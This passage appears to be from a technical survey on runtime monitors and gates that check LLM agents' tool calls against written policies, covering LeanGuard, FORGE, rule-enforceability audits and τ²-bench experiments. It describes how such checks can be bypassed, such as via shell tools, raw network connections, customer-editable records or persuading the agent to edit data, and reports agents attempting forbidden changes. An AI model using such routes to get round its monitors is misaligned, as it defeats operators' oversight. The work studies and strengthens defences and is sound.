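The model has nine rules. Four are enforcement rules, which the computer applies. One of these, for example, allows only certified procedures to change constrained data. The other five are certification rules, which people have to satisfy by examining the programs and permissions. A database can guarantee that only `send_certificate` creates certificates, but a person still has to verify that `send_certificate` follows the airline's policy.

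Clark and Wilson also recognised that a computer usually can't check its records against the outside world. A flight table can be consistent and still list a flight that never left. Separation of duty makes such errors less likely, because the person who benefits from a record isn't the one who writes it. It can fail if people collude or copy the same mistaken report.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

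Reference monitors and certified procedures can both refuse a change. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce only by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps taken so far in the current run, not on predictions of later steps or on what would have happened in a different run.

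It follows that the policy must judge each run by itself, and that every violation must happen at some definite point. If a run *e* breaks the policy, then

some finite beginning *b* of *e* exists such that every run starting with *b* also breaks the policy.

Policies with this form are safety properties, which roughly means that some bad event never happens. Every policy that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. But such a monitor can't enforce every safety property, because it must also be able to compute that a violation is about to occur and prevent the step that would cause it.

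"The airline never pays more than the rule allows" is a safety property. It is violated at a definite point, the overpayment, and the tool can refuse the call just before then. "Every customer who qualifies and asks for a certificate eventually receives one" is a liveness property. However long Kim has waited, a certificate tomorrow would still satisfy it, so a monitor cannot enforce it by blocking a step.

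A tool that refused every call would enforce the limit on overpayment, but it would also block every legitimate payment. LeanGuard tested agents without write permission in a simulated travel company, and they completed none of the harmless tasks.

Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. "Every such customer receives her certificate within seven days" is a safety property, because the violation is definite once the seventh day has passed. But a monitor can't stop time from passing, and blocking other calls would not send Kim her money, because someone or something has to start the payment.

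The certificate tool prevented a $200 overpayment by refusing the model's request for $400, but Kim received the correct $200 only because the model sent another call. A tool could instead correct the amount itself. A footnote in *Enforceable Security Policies* describes replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as not materially different from stopping the program. Either way, the tool runs only when the model sends a call, so it can't help if the model wrongly tells Kim that she doesn't qualify and sends none. To catch that error, the airline would need a separate process that searches past chats for compensation requests and compares them with the certificates it has issued.

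A monitor also can't enforce policies about information flow, for a different reason. *Enforceable Security Policies* explains that whether a run complies with such a policy depends on what other runs are possible. Suppose the certificate tool gave one refusal when a reservation didn't exist and another when it belonged to somebody else. A monitor couldn't detect from one conversation that the tool was revealing which reservation numbers exist, because the leak is the difference between two possible replies. The designer has to prevent it when writing the tool.

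FORGE avoids part of this limit by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check from a single run. The links it records between events represent only possible influence, so it may also block an email that reveals nothing.

### LeanGuard's rule and its proof

LeanGuard's rule for allowing a call is a modern version of the reference monitor's decision. At step *t*, the program has the proposed call *a*ₜ and a history *H*ₜ of earlier events. An adapter, which is ordinary software that reads the company's systems, takes the current state *s*ₜ and derives the relevant facts, *o*ₜ = *O*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Together these form the context *c*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *H*ₜ). Using the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call, Sankar and colleagues define the decision as

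*D*(*c*ₜ) = allow ⇔ (∃ permit *p*: *p*(*c*ₜ)) ∧ (∀ requirement *r*: *r*(*c*ₜ)) ∧ (∀ prohibition *f*: ¬*f*(*c*ₜ)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*ₜ).

The four parts are the conditions described earlier, and ErrorFree means that no check raised an error. For Kim's $400 request, a permit covers the certificate tool and the ownership requirement holds, but a requirement on the amount fails, so LeanGuard denies the call. If no permit covered the tool, LeanGuard would deny the call regardless of the other rules' results, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

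The rules can refer to history through three operators. PREVIOUS tests the preceding relevant event, ONCE tests whether a matching event has ever occurred, and SINCE tests whether a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. For example, a rule can use ONCE to require that the agent has read a reservation before changing it. All three operators refer only to past events, as Schneider's limit requires.

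The soundness theorem has two parts. The first is that, for every policy and context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formal meaning of the rule. The second is that the software sends a call to its tool only after LeanGuard has allowed it. The researchers define the formal meaning separately from the program, in a logic for statements about sequences of events. Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, verifies the proof when a programmer builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't need a new proof for each call.

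This rules out some errors that ordinary tests could easily miss, such as a time window that starts from the wrong event when one rule contains another. But to conclude from the theorem that an agent can't make a forbidden change, we must also assume that the adapter reports the company's systems faithfully and that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard.

Even then, an action counts as forbidden only if the Lean rules forbid it. For τ²-bench, the researchers drafted 45 rules, in 583 lines, with the help of a language model and corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the part of the written policies that a tool can enforce. If someone translated a clause wrongly, the proof applies to the wrong translation.

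### FORGE's contract

Palumbo and colleagues make a similar promise for FORGE. If FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives are faithful, then no action that the policy denies will run. Sankar and colleagues describe this as an assume-guarantee contract on observable state, in which the monitor guarantees compliance as long as the surrounding system meets the assumptions.

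The contract requires more of the observations than LeanGuard's assumption does, because FORGE's rules can depend on how one event influenced another. Under a rule that blocks tainted emails, a missing link between an untrusted document and an email can let a forbidden email through, while an unnecessary link can only make FORGE stricter. Before deciding, FORGE waits until its policy engine has received every recorded event that the action may depend on. This keeps its information about the agent's own activity up to date, but doesn't refresh the airline's flight table.

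FORGE relies on an existing engine to evaluate its rules and has no equivalent of LeanGuard's machine-checked proof. Such a proof matters more for rules that combine several time conditions than for a short policy that compares an amount with a record, where an error in the rule or the data is more likely than an error in a mature engine. Both systems depend on the written rules matching what the operator intended, and Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let an agent alter the monitor or its rules.

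### A stale record

Suppose the airline cancels a flight at noon and reinstates it at 2:05, but the certificate tool reads a copy of the flight table that updates every hour. At 2:20 the copy still lists the flight as cancelled, so the tool pays a passenger $200 for a trip that is going ahead. The tool has applied the rule correctly to the facts it received. LeanGuard's theorem would still hold, because it covers the step from the facts to the decision and not the adapter that supplied the facts.

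Comparing revision numbers doesn't help if the tool reads them from the same hourly copy, because the copy hasn't changed between the check and the payment. The tool can also turn away a customer who qualifies. If the airline cancels a flight at 2:05, the copy still lists it as on time until the next update.

Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about old results suggests that the tool should read the airline's main flight system at the moment of payment. If that is too slow, the tool can store the time of each fact and answer "could not check" when the fact is too old. Neither remedy helps if an employee entered the wrong flight status in the main system. Catching that error requires a comparison with an independent source, such as the airport's departure data.

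### A second route to the database

After a storm, an employee may run a script that writes certificates for hundreds of passengers directly into the database. A gate in front of the agent's tools can't check those payments. The script can also cause errors in the checked tool. If the script doesn't store a reservation number with each certificate, `send_certificate` finds no earlier payment for Kim's trip and pays her again.

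An agent may have a way around the checks, such as a tool that runs any command on a computer. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't determine their effects in advance, but it can block only commands that pass through it. FORGE likewise doesn't cover a program that opens a raw network connection outside the software libraries FORGE monitors. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* warns that even systems built for security contain flaws that make it possible to bypass the intended restrictions.

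The airline can fix this by applying Clark and Wilson's enforcement rule and setting its database permissions so that only the account that runs `send_certificate` can create a certificate. The storm script then has to call the same function, because a direct write fails.

### A wrongly encoded clause

A programmer might write the τ²-bench airline's cancellation rule as:

```
allow if not flown and booked_within_24_hours
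         or airline_cancelled
         or business_class
         or insurance_covers_reason
```

The ban on flown trips should cover every cancellation, but most programming languages group "and" before "or", so the ban applies only to the 24-hour condition. A business-class passenger can take her flight, cancel it afterwards and get her money back. The tool makes this mistake for every such passenger, even though the records are accurate and every call goes through the monitor.

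Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule, and that the written policy justifies each rule. A hurried reviewer could decide that the faulty code passes both checks, since it mentions every condition. Palumbo and colleagues also suggest asking under what conditions the rules would block a sensitive action, which is more likely to work here. A reviewer who asks whether any flown trip can be cancelled will see at once that the brackets are missing.

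LeanGuard lets programmers prove the answers to such questions. Sankar and colleagues proved that, under its policies for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, every allowed call has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where it needs approval, an unused confirmation. Someone still has to think of each property before trying to prove it. For example, an airline could try to prove that no allowed cancellation involves a trip already flown, and the attempt would fail until someone corrected the code.

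### A record that the requester can edit

Suppose the airline's website has a form where customers report problems, and the form saves their answers in a field of the reservation called `disruption_reason`. A programmer uses this field in the certificate tool because it is easier to read than the flight table. A customer enters "cancelled by airline" in the form and asks the agent for compensation the next day. The tool then finds her own entry and treats it as a record that supports her claim.

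The adapter reported the database accurately, so the observations are faithful in a narrow sense. The mistake was to treat this field as an authority on flights. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the customer's statement is still unconstrained data, because no certified procedure checked it against anything before storing it. An agent with a tool that saves notes to the field can create the same problem without the form. FORGE could trace the note back to the customer only if its event graph linked Tuesday's reading of the field to Monday's entry.

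Fields that look more official can have the same weakness. The certificate amount, for example, depends on the number of passengers. If an airline lets customers add a passenger to a reservation after its flight is cancelled, Kim can add a third passenger and qualify for $300. Each step follows its own rule, and the tool reads a genuine passenger list. The tool should use the list as it stood when the airline cancelled the flight.

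The designer can use separation of duty to look for such cases. For every field that affects a payment, the designer can list who can change it, directly or through another tool. The list has to include the agent, because a customer who can't edit a record may be able to persuade the agent to edit it.

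## Which policy rules a tool can decide

Because the airline keeps a flight table, the certificate tool can reject a false claim that a flight was cancelled. Other rules in the same policy concern what the customer asked for or how the agent should speak, and the airline has no table for checking those. A rule is state-decidable if code can decide it from the call's arguments and the current records. The share of such rules in a policy largely determines how much of it a re-verifying tool can enforce.

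### Benchmarks without checkable rules

Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, first looked at whether agent benchmarks state their rules precisely enough to be checked. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety rules, and another 19 give only a general goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". Together these groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven state requirements that someone could verify, and the other five provide too little information to classify.

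The researchers tried to work out missing rules from the benchmarks' expected answers, but the answers often conflicted. In one task from CRMArenaPro, which tests agents that handle customer and sales records, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. In another task, the question is almost the same but the agent is supposed to answer it, so no single rule fits both.

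These figures describe what researchers test, and a company's own policies may be more precise. Of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements, five apply those requirements to all of the agent's work, and all five test agents with a narrow job. An airline can list in advance what may happen to a booking, but such a list is much harder to write for an assistant that can open any website or file.

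### The Carnegie Mellon rule audit

Hong and colleagues audited individual rules from τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They treated each sentence of the two benchmarks' policies as a candidate rule. To cover a riskier field, they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records but has no safety policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules for it from a description of the assistant's job and tools. The researchers then used GPT-5 for a hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them. This gave 5,138 more candidates, which they sampled, merged and split until 38 remained.

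They set aside sentences that were not rules for the agent, such as "User's profile contains their email". They counted each remaining rule as enforceable if at least one of six mechanisms could enforce it:

- API validation compares a call with the data before the tool runs, for example to check who owns a ticket.
- A schema constraint rejects output that doesn't have a permitted form.
- User confirmation comes from ordinary software instead of the model.
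- A response template replaces the model's message with fixed text.
- Temporal logic controls the order of calls.
- Information-flow control restricts where data may go.

| Benchmark | Candidate rules | In scope | Enforceable by code | By API validation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
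| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages that Hong and colleagues report for API validation, the mechanism closest to a re-verifying tool. API validation covers about two-thirds of the enforceable rules and about half of all the rules in scope. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raises the total to 88 of the 93 enforceable rules, or 95%. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control. An operator can therefore enforce most of these rules with simple mechanisms, but some of those mechanisms belong in the software around the agent, not in the tool.

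The 74% figure has several weaknesses. It rests on three policies, one of which was written by language models that the researchers had asked for verifiable rules. People labelled the rules by hand and discussed borderline cases until they agreed. They labelled 34 medical rules enforceable but never implemented ten of them, because these need expert knowledge such as the right dosage unit for each drug. Code could probably enforce those ten rules once a doctor supplied the missing details. Without the ten rules, the total falls to 83 of 126, or 66%. Hong and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because other mechanisms might enforce more rules, but it is a lower bound only for these three policies, and only if the labels are right.

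A separate count of the τ²-bench airline policy gives a lower share. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divided the policy into 43 requirements. By their labels, 14 need only the call's arguments, 10 need a record, and 19 depend on the conversation, so 24 of the 43 (56%) are state-decidable. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Hong and colleagues treat a consent rule as enforceable by code if software asks for the confirmation, whereas Kang and colleagues class it as dependent on the conversation.

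Some labels are also open to dispute. Kang and colleagues classify the $100-per-passenger rule as needing the conversation, because the agent must first confirm the facts. But the rewritten certificate tool reads those facts from the flight table. They also classify the ban on changing a trip's destination as needing only the tool call's arguments, although a tool would have to compare the new flights with the existing reservation.

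### Four groups of rules that resist code

Hong and colleagues found four recurring groups among the 33 rules that they thought code probably could not enforce.

Some rules concern tone, such as a requirement that a medical assistant remain neutral. A refund or prescription tool can't check these rules because it never receives the agent's messages to the user. A response template can guarantee neutral wording, but only for replies written in advance.

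Other rules forbid unsupported statements. The airline agent "should not provide any information not provided by the user or available tools". Code could compare a fare the agent quotes with the fare a tool returned. The claim "this flight is hardly ever late" would be harder to check, because no field in the tool's output corresponds to it.

A third group of rules sets the order of the conversation. For example, an airline agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of her trip. Code can easily enforce the order of tool calls, for instance by blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in. But the order of questions is harder to enforce, especially when a customer gives her name, destination and dates in her first message.

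The last group of rules needs common-sense judgement. The airline's policy forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. "My flight was cancelled and I've lost a day's pay" might be a request or only a complaint, and two employees could reasonably disagree about which.

### What a rewritten rule loses

An operator can sometimes replace a vague rule with a checkable one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Taken literally, this requires the customer to send a one-word message. The table compares this literal version with two other possible versions.

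| Compensation tool runs only if | Example of a wrong refusal | Example of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's whole message is "compensation" | "I'd like compensation, please" | The agent offers it and the customer repeats the word |
| A customer message contains a listed word, such as "compensation" or "refund" | "What will you pay me for this?" | "I don't want compensation, just a seat tomorrow" |
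| The customer pressed a "request compensation" button | She asked clearly, but only in the chat | The agent told her to press the button |

Kang and colleagues criticise PCAS, a rule-based monitor, because its published airline policy searches messages for chosen keywords and so can miss a paraphrase. Longer keyword lists do not fully solve this problem.

All three versions also control a different event from the original rule. The policy forbids an unprompted offer, which the agent makes in a message, while the rewritten rules block the later payment. An agent could still promise Kim a certificate that the tool then blocks. This would save the airline money but leave her angrier than if nobody had mentioned compensation.

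For rules about the order of the conversation, Hong and colleagues propose a stricter version in which separate agents handle separate stages. The agent that collects the customer's details would have no access to booking tools. This enforces the order, but the operator has to rebuild the system. A customer who explains everything at once may also have to repeat herself unless the first agent passes her message on.

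### Facts that exist only in the conversation

Kang and colleagues prove that a check can't make up for missing conversation by analysing the call more carefully. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only *A* does best if it estimates the average of *p* over all the histories that lead to the same call. Compared with a check that also sees *H*, its expected squared error is larger by

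E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)].

Suppose half of all $200 certificate calls follow a customer's request and half follow an unprompted offer, with every other condition met. The true probability is then 1 or 0, the best estimate is ½, and the extra error is ¼. If the check has to return yes or no, it will be wrong half the time. The same is true of a tool that reads the flight table, because the table is identical in both cases.

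PolicyGuard, a checker by Kang and colleagues, is a language model that reads the policy and the conversation before each change to the database and can block the change. Kang and colleagues ran one version on the τ²-bench airline tasks with GPT-5.4, then removed the messages between customer and agent from its input, leaving the tool calls and results. On the 26 tasks that require a change, the success rate fell from 26% to zero across 104 runs. On the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, it rose from 96% to 99%. On a test made up only of forbidden requests, the checker would therefore have scored higher without the conversation.

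Sometimes the operator can have software create the missing record, as with the stored approvals described earlier. This would also work for another airline rule, against adding checked bags that the customer didn't request. If the customer chooses the number of bags on a screen, the tool can compare the call with that choice.

When no such record is practical, the model has to judge what the customer meant, but the tool can still limit the damage. If the model wrongly decides that Kim asked for compensation, the certificate tool checks her eligibility, the flight and the amount, so the airline pays no more than it would have owed her if she had asked.

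### PROBE's division of 20 policies

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulates a flight-booking service with 20 policies. It uses code to detect violations of 16 of them, including those on passenger numbers and restricted destinations. It uses a language model as a judge for the other four, which concern whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation, or revealed internal pricing.

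The counts make the division look cleaner than it is. One of the 16 rules forbids the agent to invent flight information, which falls into Hong and colleagues' group of unsupported statements. Code can enforce a narrow version of this rule by comparing claims about flights with tool results. Another tells the agent to recommend more profitable fares "when appropriate", and a programmer has to decide what "appropriate" means before code can check compliance.

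The model judge performed badly on its four policies. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one. The judge matched their shared label in 39.6% of the remaining 207. It reported violations in 159 cases, while the researchers found them in 42, and 121 of its reports were false. If an operator had used it as a gate, it would have blocked 73% of the acceptable cases. Repeated calls to the judge had agreed more than 90% of the time, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy.

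All of the judge's reports of missing confirmation were wrong. The agent under test hardly ever tried to change a booking, so there was almost nothing to confirm, and code that first checked for a booking call would have avoided most of these errors. Mishra and colleagues later rescored all 20 policies with code, though they accept that this may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, a search for internal fare codes won't catch an agent that describes the pricing tiers in ordinary words.

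### Enforcing a model's reading of text

A bad judge does more harm when it can block actions. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers to do something at the right moment while it is busy with other work. The paper reports that its best agent, running on GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 65.1%, where both missed actions and false alarms lower the score.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, ran two Qwen models on their only simulated week, which has 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene and chooses from a menu any tasks that are now due. Some tasks become due when a cue appears in the scene, while others depend on a clock or a hidden state that the agent has to look up. The model behind each agent also used the text to compile a record of pending tasks and their cues.

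The researchers compared several ways of using this record. The simplest was to show it to the agent. In a stricter version, a separate call to the same model decided which tasks were due, and a gate refused all others. With the smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent scored 0.63 without the record, 0.72 when shown it, and 0.55 when the gate enforced the model's judgement. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those tasks were due. With a gate that refused only tasks already done or cancelled, the agent scored 0.66. With the larger Qwen3-235B, it scored 0.77 when shown the record and between 0.70 and 0.72 with the gates.

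Misreading may not explain all 17 wrong refusals, because the strict gate also refused a task tied to a clock time if the agent hadn't read the clock, even when the agent had guessed correctly. The test covers only one week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other tasks. Still, one plausible reason for the result is that the gate relied on the same model's reading of much the same text, and that reading overrode the agent's own. The certificate tool, by contrast, gets its facts from the flight table. Zhang and colleagues also found that a gate helped the larger model on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where it enforced state-decidable rules.

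Even a small error rate can matter in a long conversation. In another of their tests, an agent had to carry out the steps of a project over 44 turns, and a model matched each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, correct matches fell from 100% to about 98%, leaving roughly one misread request per conversation. The gated agent completed 78% of conversations without a mistake, down from 100%.

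### A test for a policy clause

Kang and colleagues' proof suggests a simple test for whether a tool can decide a clause. The designer keeps the tool call and the records fixed, then tries to write two conversations that require different answers under the clause. If nobody can find such a pair, the tool can decide the clause, provided the customer can't edit the records. If there is a pair, the tool lacks the fact that distinguishes the two conversations, and the designer can look for a way to record it.

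The airline's policy lets customers add checked bags to a booking but not remove them. The tool can decide whether a change follows this rule by comparing the new number of bags in the call with the old number in the reservation. The rule applies even if Kim explains that she has packed less than she expected or that the agent added a bag by mistake.

Another clause allows a cancellation if the customer's insurance covers the reason, and it covers only health and weather. In one conversation Kim cancels because she has the flu, and in the other because her meeting has moved to a different week. The call and the records are the same in both, but only the first cancellation is allowed. The tool can still check the rest of the rule, including whether Kim has insurance. If no other ground for cancelling applies, the tool needs a record of the illness, such as a note from an employee who has seen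 a doctor's letter. Without such a record, the agent should pass the case to an employee.

The policy also forbids the agent to give subjective recommendations. A tool can't check this rule, because the agent can break it by writing "the morning flight is much nicer" without calling a tool. The airline has to leave the rule in the model's instructions and read a sample of the chats to see how often the agent breaks it.

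## Experiments on ordinary customer-service tasks

Most studies of re-verification leave the benchmark's tools unchanged and put the check in a gate in front of them. The gate can apply the same rules as a rewritten `send_certificate` because it can read the same database, but the model still has the old function with its old arguments. These experiments therefore measure the effect of refusing forbidden calls, but not the effect of a better interface, such as one that takes the user number from the login.

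A correct gate stops every call that its rules forbid, but its effect on the customer's task is less certain. After a blocked call, the agent may find a permitted way to help the customer, explain that the policy doesn't allow the request, or get stuck.

### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short gates for τ²-bench's airline domain. The gates block cancellations that break the policy, wrong baggage charges and removals, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, played the agent, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, played the customer. Each of the 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without.

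Before scoring, the researchers deleted refused calls from the record, because the benchmark's scoring program repeats the recorded tool calls on a fresh copy of the database, where there are no gates. Otherwise, a cancellation that a gate had refused during the conversation would have gone through during scoring.

With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 conversations (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%). The 95% interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 points. Because the gain could have been partly luck with only five attempts per task, Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds. They found almost the same gain, from 231 to 323 successes in 750 conversations. The researchers had written the gates from the policy and tested them only on the same 50 tasks in both experiments, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

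If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they refused something. They refused 132 calls, spread over 26 of the tasks. On these tasks success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while on the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

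About four-fifths of the gain therefore comes from tasks where a gate acted, and nearly all of it depends on the cancellation gate. The agent also became more consistent, solving 13 of the 50 tasks in all five attempts, up from four. But it still failed two-thirds of the time on tasks where a gate refused a change, because blocking a wrong change doesn't show the model the right one.

Reddy and colleagues then ran the same gates with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points with an interval from 0.4 to 20.8. They ran each task five times and did not repeat the experiment on new seeds, so the evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o-mini.

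Gates refused calls from the newer model in 43 conversations, about half the older model's 83. On the 18 tasks where this happened, the newer model's success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, which suggests that it was better at finding another solution after a refusal. On the other 32 tasks, the rate fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%. The newer model also did worse than before on three tasks where a gate refused calls, so gates chosen for one model can hinder another.

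### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

After auditing the policy rules, Hong and colleagues ran an experiment on those they had judged enforceable. They wrapped checks for these rules around the benchmark's existing tools and ran a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks. The agents were GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. Both had the full policy in their prompt, whether or not the checks were in place.

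GPT-4o solved 18 tasks on the first try without the checks and 24 with them. GPT-5 went from 34 to 35. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 1.00), and with only 50 pairs of conversations the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Without the checks, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in ten of its 50 conversations. Preventing all such violations produced only one more success, so a violation should not be treated as equivalent to a failed task. In some of those ten conversations, the agent may also have failed for another reason, or the benchmark may have scored the conversation as a success despite the violation.

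Counting violations in the unguarded runs took an extra step for six of the 16 tools, because their checks needed an argument that the tools themselves didn't take. The cancellation tool, for example, takes only a ticket number, but the ownership check also needs a user number. Whenever the agent called one of these tools, the researchers paused the conversation and asked the model to repeat the call with the extra argument. They used the repeated call to check for a violation, then resumed the conversation from the original call. If the model couldn't supply the argument, they counted the run as unsafe. If it wouldn't reproduce the call after several tries, they recorded the result as unknown, which happened in 10% of GPT-5's runs.

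The extra argument also weakens the ownership check, which compares the ticket's owner with a user number that the model supplies. A model that opened a stranger's booking could pass the check by supplying the stranger's number. Hong and colleagues report no violations with the checks in place, but this result follows from their experimental design and applies only to the rules as they coded them.

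The two other benchmarks, both run with GPT-5, had more tasks and gave clearer results. The success rate rose from 59% to 72% on 100 tasks for a car's voice assistant, and from 59% to 67% on 300 tasks with medical records. The medical gain depends partly on the baseline. GPT-5 succeeded 64% of the time in that benchmark's original design, where the agent writes its own web requests instead of calling eight fixed tools, and the increase from 64% to 67% isn't significant.

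### Counting forbidden changes in NOMOS

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into a gate. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, choosing their conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then repairs or discards rules that couldn't work, and the program keeps those that appear in at least three of five separate readings. This left ten rules for the airline policy and five for the retail policy.

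Gemma-4-26B, an open model from 2026, served as both the agent and the customer. The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of 114 retail tasks four times. Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so that they did not score the gate by its own rules. The number of permitted changes is the total minus the forbidden ones.

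| Domain | Gate | Changes made | Forbidden | Permitted | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 | – |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 | 226 |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 | – |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 | 208 |

The percentages have different denominators because a refused call never runs and so doesn't count as a change. The 2.6% is the share of forbidden changes among those that went through with the gate in place, and it doesn't measure how often the model tried to make one. The 226 refusals and 116 changes add up to 342 calls, close to the 353 changes made without the gate. Some of the refused calls may have been repeats, but the model evidently kept proposing forbidden changes, and the gate stopped them.

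Permitted changes fell only slightly on the airline tasks, from 119 to 113, and rose by more than a quarter on the retail tasks, so the low violation rate is unlikely to have come from an agent that had stopped doing anything useful. The retail increase probably occurred because most refusals there were for a missing confirmation, after which the agent could ask the customer and send the call again.

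The number of violations depends heavily on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. Sofia Kim, the customer in the earlier example, agreed to new flights and an extra bag in one reply. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change, so they would count the second change as a violation. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just listed, the airline share without the gate falls from 36.8% to 2.6%, and the retail share from 13.6% to 5.3%.

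Of the 40 forbidden retail changes that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses for which the program had produced no rule. One clause limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. Another nine were changes to a customer's address, which got through because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that makes them.

On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the interval for this gain includes zero. Consistency improved more clearly, with the chance of succeeding in all three attempts rising from 23.0% to 37.0%. The success rate on the retail tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

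In the retail tests, 52 of the 239 successful conversations without the gate contained a forbidden change, compared with 11 of the 229 with it. If violations count as failures, the success rate rises from 41.0% without the gate to 47.8% with it. On the looser reading of "yes", however, the rate without the gate was already 47.1%, so nearly all of that gain disappears.

### Showing the facts, warning and refusing

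A gate both blocks a call and gives the model information about the rule or the record. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues compared a firm refusal with weaker measures. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025 with 235 billion parameters, played both the agent and the customer. The agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks twice under each condition, always with the policy in its prompt.

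| What the software did | Success | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 39% | 26 |
| Added relevant facts and rule results to each record the agent read | 52% | 4 |
| Refused a forbidden call once, but ran it if the agent repeated it | 49% | 8 |
| Refused every forbidden call | 54% | 0 |

The firm gate raises success by 15 points, with an interval from 4 to 26. The other two measures come close enough that the experiment can't rank the three by success. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model what the records imply, for example that a booking is more than 24 hours old. Only the firm gate eliminates forbidden changes, as the last column shows, and this matters more to an airline than two points of success if a forbidden change costs money.

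A language model compiled these rules from the policy in one step. Zhang and colleagues then compared the rules with the benchmark's reference solutions and changed two of the rules. Both changes were reasonable (one allowed a swap between two New York airports), but a company with a new policy would have no reference solutions to compare its rules with.

The same gate barely helped Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model from 2026. Over four attempts at each task, its success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could be chance. Without the gate, this model already scored much higher, and only 3.5% of its conversations contained an attempted forbidden change that the gate could have caught. It still made a wrong change in 57 of 200 conversations, but in 38 of those it used a permitted call with the wrong arguments, which a policy check would not block.

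### LeanGuard on three domains

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on the airline, retail and telecom domains with five Qwen models from 2026, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters in size. Each model attempted every task once without a guard, once with a guard that gave no reason for refusing, and once with a guard that explained its refusals.

Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 changes that the Lean rules forbid, and with it they made none. Their success rate was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with the guard and explained refusals, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

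The 33 forbidden changes occurred in 28 of roughly 1,400 conversations, so preventing them could raise the overall success rate by only about two percentage points, even if the agent recovered every time. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. Of these, 551 were invalid and would have failed anyway, nearly always because a telecom agent had tried to use a tool that belongs to the customer's phone. Another 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the written policy, and some of those refusals may have kept the agent from completing a task.

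### Why the gains in task success differ

The results on τ²-bench range from a large gain to a slight loss.

| Study | Agent and release date | Tasks × attempts | Success without and with checks | Change in points (95% interval or test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | Airline, 50 × 5 | 29.6% → 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| Same, new seeds | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | Airline, 50 × 15 | 30.8% → 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
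| Same | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Airline, 50 × 5 | 61.2% → 71.6% | +10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Airline, 50 × 1 | 36% → 48% | +12 (p = 0.18) |
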